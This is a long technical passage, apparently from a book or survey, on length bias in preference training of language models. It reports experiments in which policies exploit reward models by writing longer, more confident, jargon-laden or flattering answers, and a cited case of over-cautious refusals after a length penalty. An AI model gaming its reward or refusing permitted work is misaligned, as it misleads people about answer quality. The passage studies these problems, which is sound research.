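Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets whose preferences came from different sources. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions from the StackExchange sites, and the researchers used 100,000 pairs of answers, treating the one with more upvotes as better. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies written by a language model, and the reply whose prompt asked for something unhelpful was automatically labelled as worse.

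For each dataset, the team trained a reward model and then a policy with PPO. They sorted the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much PPO had raised the average reward within each bin. They then averaged these gains, weighting each bin by its number of answers, to get the gain at unchanged length. If a policy only writes long answers more often, and they are no better than the supervised model's long answers, its average reward rises but the gain within the bins is zero.

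| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, supervised model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at unchanged length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2 per cent for WebGPT is an uncertain estimate, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few bins contained answers from both models. With three times the KL penalty, the policy averaged 120 tokens and the share rose to 15 per cent, so length still accounted for most of the gain. The share for Stack may be high because the supervised model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy couldn't gain much by writing more.

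### A reward for length alone

The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The dispatcher's 60-token and 180-token answers would each score 0.5 with a target of 120. The team evaluated the resulting policies with AlpacaFarm, which uses commercial language models in place of human raters. The table gives win rates over the supervised model, with mean token counts in brackets.

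| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The last row is evidence that the judges didn't just pick the longer answer. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight supervised answers was longer than the length-trained policy's but won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains this result. Rambling or repetitive text is improbable under the supervised model, so a policy kept close to that model can only lengthen its answers by describing more. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the experiment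 doesn't show that either reward made them more reliable.

### Attempts to stop the lengthening

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, skipped over-long answers during training, subtracted a length penalty, and rescaled the reward by its running mean and standard deviation. Policies still wrote more than the supervised model in every successful run. On WebGPT, rescaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the policy won 49 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO, which is close to parity. On RLCD, rescaling cut the average by only 12 tokens and the win rate was 41 per cent. The length penalty stopped the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it reduced the average to 72 tokens, but the policy won only 44 per cent of comparisons.

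Changing the preference data had larger effects, both good and bad. The team balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer and the shorter answer won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained on this reward wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's, and beat ordinary PPO 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

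The team also added artificial pairs that ranked the rejected answer to a prompt above a good answer to a different prompt. Although these pairs teach relevance and do not target length, on WebGPT they cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35 without reducing accuracy. The resulting policy averaged 139 tokens and won 49 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On RLCD, it wrote longer answers than ordinary PPO and won less often. No single intervention worked on all three datasets.

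### Where the bias comes from

The preferred answer is usually only a little longer than the rejected one. Always choosing the longer answer would pick the preferred one 55.7 per cent of the time on WebGPT, 59.6 on Stack and 63.1 on RLCD. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred answers average 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. Policies trained with DPO on these two datasets wrote answers about twice as long as either the preferred or the rejected ones.

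To find the cause of this amplification, Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. Where the difference was large, the model usually scored the longer answer higher, even when raters had chosen the shorter one. The model seems to learn from a small number of easy pairs that longer is better, and to learn too little from the many hard pairs to correct this. That would explain why balancing the data sometimes fails.

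Raters also contribute to the bias towards long answers. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem largely to people's preference for longer responses, and notes that a wordy, well-formatted answer can mislead both human and model judges. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 compared answers from various 13-billion-parameter models with those from an older OpenAI model. The 13-billion-parameter models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their answers. This correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since better models may also give more detailed answers.

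Longer answers sometimes contain more of what the user needs. In one WebGPT example, the question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The supervised model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then wrote well over a hundred words about magnets and the other options. A rater would be right to prefer the second answer, but a reward model trained on that choice cannot separate the effect of the correct answer from that of the extra hundred words.

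The direction of the bias also depends on what raters are judging. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO didn't lengthen the answers. This may be because refusals are short and rarely do harm.

### Changing length and little else

Long answers also tend to differ in other ways, such as containing more lists or technical terms, so a correlation with length doesn't show what the reward model is responding to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in the pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people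 judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They did so most often on vagueness and jargon, at over 50 per cent, while the commercial judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. A strong preference isn't always an error, because people may share it. Models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, but people liked lists too, so the reward models contradicted them least on lists.

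The published example for length doesn't perfectly isolate length. The short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long answer also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes daily and mentions cortisol, so it adds advice and jargon as well as length.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. They then retrained the models to score the original preferred answer above this new version. The conflict rate fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, with almost no change on RewardBench. Most of the fall came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). The rate for length fell by only 3.4 points, and the rates for lists and flattery rose slightly. The effect on length may be small because the preferred answer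 was already better before the rewriting, so a model can rank many of these pairs correctly and still reward length. Pairs made from two versions of the same answer, with the shorter one marked as better, would test this directly.

### Comparing models at equal length

Judges that favour long answers also make corrections hard to evaluate, since they may give a policy a lower score for becoming concise. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language-model judge compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a correction similar to the regression that Stiennon and colleagues had used on summaries. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model being tested and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting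 that difference to zero gives the predicted result at equal length, and the average over all instructions is the length-controlled win rate.

If a model wins 60 per cent of comparisons and its longer answers account for the whole advantage, its length-controlled win rate is 50 per cent. This correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's model rankings from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public votes on their answers.

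A length-controlled win rate does not reward brevity, though. Two policies can have the same rate even if one writes 60-token answers and the other writes 180-token answers, so a team that needs fast answers has to measure length separately. Chen and colleagues plot the win score against average length and count a method as better only if it scores higher at the same length.

### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

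Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two networks together and multiply their predictions:

combined prediction ∝ main network × small network

The small network has 560 million parameters and the main one has 7 billion. The small network is trained at a higher learning rate, on input with random noise added, so that it picks up crude patterns such as length and misses most of the meaning. Suppose it gives the longer of two answers an 80 per cent chance of winning and the main network gives it 50 per cent. The combined prediction is 80 per cent. If the longer answer won, the error is 20 points, compared with 50 for the main network alone, so the main network learns little from the pair. If the shorter answer won, the error is 80 points and the main network learns a lot. After training, the developer discards the small network and uses only the main one's scores.

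In one test on Anthropic's conversations, PPO lengthened answers by 34 per cent with an ordinary reward model and by 14 per cent with the corrected one. Human annotators preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, with each tie counted as half a win. But the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.15 for that model, and from 0.39 to 0.30 for another. Nothing in the method makes the small network learn length in particular, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not remove the bias completely.

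ODIN, the method of Chen and colleagues, specifies length directly. Its reward model gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, and training also minimises a second term:

|correlation of quality score with tokens| − correlation of length score with tokens

This term is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates with it perfectly. The policy then trains on the quality score alone. Chen and colleagues report that this almost eliminated the quality score's correlation with length and that, at equal length, the resulting policies scored higher than those trained with a length penalty. The relation between reward and length changes as the policy's answers change, so a fixed penalty that cancels the bias early in training may not do so later. ODIN can still miss some length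 bias, because zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relation. For example, a quality score could favour medium-length answers over both short and long ones and still have no correlation with length.

### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct. Park and colleagues start from the standard objective with a length penalty of α per token and repeat the derivation of DPO. The result is the usual loss with one extra term:

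loss = −log σ(m + α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer))

Here σ is the logistic function, and m is the usual DPO margin, β times the difference between the two answers' log probability ratios. The term changes the weight of each pair, 1 − σ(...), which is the probability that the loss still assigns to the wrong choice. A pair's influence on the policy is proportional to this weight. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so m is zero and every pair in ordinary DPO has a weight of 0.5. The table applies the term to the dispatcher's answers with α = 0.01, one of the values that Park and colleagues used for conversations.

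| Raters preferred | Length term | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 tokens over 60 | +1.2 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 60 tokens over 180 | −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

A vote for the short answer therefore counts more than three times as much as a vote for the long one. An α of 0.01 equals a length penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens. The effect is similar to that of Shen and colleagues' small network, but a fixed multiple of length replaces the network.

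Park and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the preferred ones in the datasets. Adding the length term hardly changed overall win rates, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Raising β also keeps DPO's answers short, but at about the same answer length, policies trained with the length term had win rates nearly 20 per cent higher on conversations and 15 per cent higher on summaries.

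In one run on the conversations, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but length and KL divergence kept rising. With the length term, the win rate improved throughout training and ended higher, with answers almost half as long and less than 40 per cent of the divergence.

The researchers also examined the reward implied by the trained policy's probabilities. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of its variance on answers the policy wrote, even in models trained with the length term. Testing only on held-out preference pairs would have missed this bias. As in the gold-model experiments, the error appeared on answers unlike the training data.

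### Subtracting a length curve

An existing reward model can also be corrected after training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, plot the scores of many answers against their lengths and fit a smooth curve to the average. They then subtract the part of each lead that the curve predicts:

corrected lead = (score of B − score of A) − (curve at B's length − curve at A's length)

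The dispatcher's long answer, B, scores 0.8 higher than the short answer, A. If 180-token answers score 1.0 higher on average than 60-token answers, subtracting that difference puts B 0.2 below A.

Across 33 reward models, the correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points, and strongly biased models changed most. It needs no new data or training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Using corrected scores to label preference pairs for DPO also raised the policies' length-controlled win rates.

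The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If half of that 1.0 difference reflected better content, the corrected lead should be 0.3, and the long answer should still win. The curve also combines scores from different prompts, although comparisons alone don't put these on a common scale, so it may partly reflect which questions call for long answers.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build the curve into training. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model. A small network that receives only an answer's length then learns to predict its score. After that, the two take turns every eight steps. The small network updates its curve, and the reward model trains on a loss with two parts:

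loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |correlation of score with the curve's prediction|

Reward scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. The bias is therefore steepest at the lengths that short-answer tasks need. A constant penalty per token that is right on average would be too weak below 100 tokens and too strong above that.

Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models on Anthropic's conversations, then used each to label 8,000 pairs for DPO. These are the results with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The win rate is length-controlled and measured against the supervised model.

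| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when they preferred the shorter | Mean tokens after DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the uncorrected reward model was right only 47.6 per cent of the time when people preferred the shorter answer, which is worse than guessing. FiMi-RM raised this to 66.4 per cent. ODIN helped Gemma more than Qwen, cutting the trained policy's answers from 267 tokens to 214. FiMi-RM cut them further, to 189. The comparison covers one dataset, and Zhao and colleagues ran it to test their own method.

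### What a correction may remove

All these methods risk removing useful information along with the bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may depend partly on length, since a thorough explanation with evidence is usually longer than a vague one. On their test data, people preferred the longer answer 58 per cent of the time. If part of that preference reflects better content, a reward model that doesn't depend on length loses useful information. FiMi-RM lost 7 points of accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and with Qwen its overall accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.8 per cent.

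They reply that the lost accuracy never reflected understanding, since a model that always chose the longer answer would be right on every one of those pairs without reading them. They also point to the trained policies, which improved on other benchmarks. The length-controlled win rate is weak support because it discounts length in much the same way as the correction does. The ordinary win rate is better evidence. With Qwen, it rose from 61.7 to 67.3 per cent even though the answers were almost a third shorter, which a judge that favours length would have penalised.

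That answers the objection for general conversation, to the extent that a GPT-4 judge is reliable. It doesn't show that shorter answers are as accurate. When researchers re-tested such corrections in 2026, a length penalty made one model less accurate and more confident. The right length also varies from prompt to prompt. Some users ask for detail, and a chest X-ray report has to be longer when there is more to report. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Bu and co-authors that adjusts the reward based on an analysis of each prompt, so that a question needing a full explanation doesn't get the same correction as one needing only a name.

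## A length penalty that made a model less accurate and more confident

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a length penalty, then tested its factual accuracy and stated confidence, which win rates don't measure. The model had become less accurate but more confident in its answers.

### The training run

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had 8 billion parameters. Lamparth and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general instructions, and applied a length penalty of λ points per 100 tokens.

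They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value, changing only the random seed. They measured the length of each policy's answers to 50 new UltraFeedback prompts. To measure accuracy, they used 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which a model answers in its own words. Each policy gave its best guess and its estimate of the probability that the guess was right, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared the guess with the known answer. The policies also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects.

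| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bands by confidence. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the heaviest penalty, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65, so withholding the least confident answers is less useful.

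At 50 tokens a second, cutting 34 tokens saves 0.68 seconds per answer, but the policy also got 15 fewer questions right in every 100. At that rate, it would lose one right answer for every 4.5 seconds of generation saved. This may overstate the time saved, because the lengths come from the UltraFeedback prompts. A TriviaQA reply contains little more than a guess and a probability, so the policy had few tokens to cut.

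The penalty at λ = 8 is very heavy. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, an answer with 100 extra tokens would score higher after the penalty only if raters preferred it by odds of more than about 3,000 to 1. At λ = 4 the odds are about 55 to 1, and at the 1 point per 100 tokens in the dispatcher example they are less than 3 to 1. The loss of accuracy at λ = 4 was also too small to distinguish from chance with four seeds. The run therefore suggests that heavy penalties can do harm, but it doesn't establish whether a mild one does.

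### Why a length penalty could raise confidence

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to a link between length and hedging. Models can write more when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications and alternatives, but reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores. The paper cites a 2025 study by Leng and co-authors, in which reward models gave the same answer a higher score when it was followed by a statement of greater confidence. It also cites work that traces this preference to human raters, who tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty.

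Suppose the dispatcher's model adds a warning that the burns unit may be full. The reward model might add 0.3 points for the extra length and subtract 0.2 for the doubt. The warning gains 0.1 points overall, so training keeps it. If a length penalty cancels the 0.3 points, the warning loses 0.2 points, and training removes it. The reward model penalizes doubt as much as before, but the length bonus no longer offsets that penalty. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias gives another more influence over the policy.

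They did not test this mechanism directly, but they suggest doing so by comparing answers to the same prompt and checking whether the reward model's scores rise with stated confidence when length is held constant. The mechanism also explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because removing a warning doesn't make a right answer wrong. Mean confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15.

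Features other than confidence could also have gained influence. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the same reward model in 2026 and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 features that a language-model judge disliked. These included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting details. A policy that learned to invent details could well become less accurate, although the auditors caution that a policy need not learn every bias in its reward model.

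### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

Preference training alone didn't cause the drop in accuracy and calibration, because the policies trained without the penalty (λ = 0) were as accurate and as well calibrated as the starting model. The penalty probably didn't damage the model generally either, since its MMLU scores held steady. But MMLU is multiple choice, so it tests whether a model can recognise an answer, while TriviaQA tests whether it can produce one. The penalty may have harmed only the model's ability to produce answers.

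The confidence scale alone can't explain the results either. A developer can sometimes correct overconfidence by rescaling, for instance by reading every stated 84 per cent as 41 per cent. But rescaling doesn't change which answers are right or how confidence ranks them, so accuracy and AUROC would stay just as low.

Refusals are harder to rule out. A length penalty might encourage them because they take few tokens. The judge would find that a refusal didn't match the known answer, so accuracy would fall without any increase in false statements. The dispatcher would much prefer a refusal to the name of the wrong hospital. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals. They consider an increase unlikely because the judge compared replies with known answers and because rescaling can't account for the drop, but both points could be true even if refusals rose. The higher stated confidence is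 better evidence against a rise in refusals, unless the policy refused without stating any confidence.

The paper cites a case where a length penalty may have had this effect. In 2025, Miao and co-authors trained three models with PPO and the same kind of penalty, but the judge's preference for the models' answers still declined late in training. The researchers attributed the decline to over-cautious refusals.

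The true loss could also be much smaller or larger than 15 points, because the 95 per cent interval for accuracy runs from 29 to 52 per cent at λ = 8, compared with 53 to 58 per cent at λ = 0. A single language model graded all the TriviaQA answers, and if it was stricter with short ones, part of the drop is an artefact of the grading. The paper is a preprint, and its training run used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

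To help find the cause, researchers could prompt the unpenalised policy to answer as briefly as the penalised one. If its accuracy then fell by as much, the short answers themselves would be the problem; otherwise, the cause would be how the penalty changed the policy.

### Why fixed test answers can't settle the matter

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as those in RewardBench. A correction that measures and subtracts the effect of length on reward in these answers will necessarily pass a test for length bias on the same answers. But the trained policy writes different answers, where length may relate differently to other features.

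Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by their effect on the policy's answers. A correction succeeds if the answers' true quality rises and no other unwanted feature changes. If quality rises but another unwanted feature also changes, they call the success contaminated. If another unwanted feature changes and quality doesn't rise, one bias has replaced another, and this substitution is harmful when quality falls. If quality falls and no other unwanted feature changes, the developer has overcorrected. A correction can also leave quality and the other unwanted features unchanged.

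Their first theorem shows that identical results on a fixed test can precede very different outcomes. The proof uses a reward that adds up three features of an answer, which we can take to be length, confidence and true quality. The correction removes length from the sum. The three features are uncorrelated in the test answers, but they may be correlated in the answers that the reference model writes. Under the exact solution of the standard objective, removing length changes the average of each other feature by a simple amount:

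change in feature = −(its correlation with length in the reference model's answers) / β

The table applies this formula with β = 1 to four reference models like those in the proof.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
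| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same in every row, so any score calculated from the test answers must be the same too, even if the developer knows the true quality of each answer. But the same corrected reward model can improve one policy and harm another.

The formula also explains a rise in confidence like the one in the training run. If a reference model's confident answers tend to be short, confidence correlates negatively with length, so removing length from the reward raises confidence. But the classification counts changes in either direction. Confidence falls in the two middle rows, which a developer might welcome in an overconfident model.

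The second theorem states that a developer can distinguish these outcomes by comparing the answers of a policy trained on the original reward with those of one trained on the corrected reward. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the comparison measures the changes that define the outcomes. The comparison also works for policies trained with DPO, because it uses only their answers. In practice, this is difficult because the developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of unwanted features to track. If the comparison finds no substitution, that rules it out only among the listed features.

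The first theorem has an exception. If the test answers come from the reference model, the developer can weight each one by exp(reward / β) to estimate how the trained policy would behave. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

### Two published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections using best-of-n. The first, from Huang and colleagues, subtracts a length curve from a reward model's scores. The second, from a 2026 paper by Fein and co-authors, finds and removes the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each selected the highest-scoring answer, with and without the corrections.

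On AlpacaEval prompts, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Those correlations pool answers to different prompts, but best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations before and after the subtraction, and the corrected version's length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected one.

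| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer ones. The share of correct answers fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent with the RewardBench 2 model and changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points with the others.

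These results confirm that a pooled correlation near zero can hide a length bias in the comparisons that matter. They are weaker evidence that the remaining bias lowers quality, because win rates all changed by less than 2 points and the reward model with the largest remaining correlation also had the highest win rate. Lamparth and colleagues measured no other unwanted features in this test, so they can't tell whether the two losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

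The method that removes a direction from the activations did better on AlpacaEval. With four reward models, it won between 51.5 and 54.4 per cent of comparisons, but with the RewardBench 2 model it won only 46.2 per cent. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so they were comparing their own method with another group's. They also ran the length curve at a single strength instead of tuning it for each reward model.

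### What earlier studies left unmeasured

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and concluded that none had reported enough to show that a correction removed one bias without strengthening another. Five had at least one setting in which quality fell, counting the two corrections in the re-test. Twelve more reported better answers from the trained policy but didn't report how other unwanted features changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the policy's answers. Many of these corrections may still work, but the published results don't show whether they do.

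The recommended way to check the corrected reward model is to use it for best-of-n or in a short training run. The developer then measures the quality of the answers with a judge independent of the reward, and tracks at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two reference models from different families are better than one, because the outcome can depend on the reference model. The training run with Llama used only one reference model.

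Sycophancy is on the list because it may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people Reddit users had judged in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage agreement, but in the training run it didn't significantly change how often the policy abandoned an answer when the user questioned it.

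Developers should also report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after a correction. Halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling β, but a test of ranking accuracy won't detect it because the rankings stay the same. If quality falls, developers can repeat the test with half or a quarter of the correction. If either improves on the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If neither does, length was probably a real indicator of quality.

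For a task like the dispatcher's, the most important addition is a set of task questions with known answers. Judged by the MMLU scores and the shorter answers alone, the length penalty would have appeared to work.

### Learning brevity from short, correct examples

A model can also learn to be brief from its training data. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI trained models to answer questions about images, some on a public dataset and others on a version it had curated to be concise and correct. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on the curated data averaged about 30 tokens per answer and got 69.1 per cent right across 20 benchmarks. Qwen3.5-4B, a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning, averaged 1,284 tokens and got 70.4 per cent right. At 50 tokens a second, an average answer would take 0.6 seconds from the DatologyAI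 model and 26 seconds from Qwen3.5-4B.

The curated model was also 14.2 points more accurate than the model of the same size trained on the original data, and it used less than half the computation per correct answer. Brevity was compatible with accuracy here, but curation changed more than the length of the examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from shortening them.

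Longer answers kept some advantages. DatologyAI estimates that its models were 4 to 7 points less accurate than the Qwen models after a statistical adjustment for length. The two 4-billion-parameter models were hard to compare this way because their answers almost never had similar lengths. Written-out reasoning beat concise answers in four of eight skill groups among 2-billion-parameter models, but in only one among 4-billion-parameter models, where concise answers did better in four. The company was testing its own product, and only on questions about images.

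A length penalty relies on the reward model's score to keep important content in an answer, and that score may undervalue a necessary warning. Short, correct examples instead show the model directly what a brief answer should keep, provided that they cover the kinds of question it will face.

### Shorter text can be harder to read

Fewer tokens don't always mean proportionally less work for the reader. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty, such as strings of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs, and relative clauses that omit an optional "that". They studied nine recent models from four developers in conversation, coding and essays. All nine used rare word combinations more often than human writers did, and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that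 normally need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites".

To test whether pressure for brevity could cause such changes, Clark and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a length penalty. The model turned structured descriptions of events into sentences, and most descriptions had both a shorter and a longer correct wording. Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model omit the optional "that" more than 98 per cent of the time. People vary their choice with the context and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are less predictable.

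The preference for short wordings spread to closely related constructions that were absent from training, such as "so that". It spread to only one of four less similar constructions, and only without a KL penalty. The penalty also made the shift towards shorter wordings more gradual, which gives developers one way to limit it.

The experiment measured wording, not how well readers understood it. The reward also did not depend on clarity, whereas human raters can mark down answers they find hard to follow. Clark and colleagues note that human feedback has tended to lengthen answers, so they suspect that the dense style of recent models comes mainly from training on mathematics and code, where the reward depends on a correct result. The style is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 had lower values than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features.

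*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares reading times for human-written texts and language models' rewrites of them. The rewrites were shorter and took slightly less time to read overall, but each word took longer. The increase in time per word tended to be larger when the model had shortened the original more.

Denser wording could slow readers enough to cancel much of the time a length penalty saves. In the Llama experiment, answers averaged 204 tokens without a penalty and 170 with the heaviest one. At 6 tokens a second, a person would need 34 seconds to read the longer answer and about 28 to read the shorter one. If the denser wording slowed the reader to 5 tokens a second, the shorter answer would also take 34 seconds.

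## Chest X-ray reports trained on automated preferences

Radiologists write short reports of what they find on chest X-rays, and other doctors use these reports to decide on treatment. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can draft them. A false or missing finding could harm the patient, and unnecessary text takes up the time of whoever checks the draft. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied preference training to this task without asking radiologists to compare any reports.

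### Pairs made from existing reports

Hein and colleagues considered it too expensive to collect enough comparisons from radiologists, who are already scarce and overworked. They instead used MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of X-rays from a hospital emergency department, in which every X-ray already had a radiologist's report that could serve as a reference. The policy was CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate such reports. It wrote four reports for each of 80,000 cases, and an automated metric scored each one against the radiologist's. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring reports became a preference pair. If all four had the same score, the researchers dropped the case.

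The metric compares two texts, so it doesn't need to interpret the X-ray. The team tried two metrics. GREEN uses a 7-billion-parameter language model to identify clinically significant errors, as well as findings that match the reference. BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning and isn't specialized for medicine, so it could give a high score to a report that differs from the reference by one important word, such as the "no" before "pneumothorax" (air around the lung).

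The preferences in this experiment are thus fully automated. The reward is only implicit, because the researchers used DPO and four related methods. One of these adds the length term of Park and colleagues to DPO. IPO (identity preference optimisation) trains the model towards a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected reports, rather than an ever larger one. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) treats each report separately as good or bad, and ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to ordinary imitation training.

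### Reports that repeated themselves

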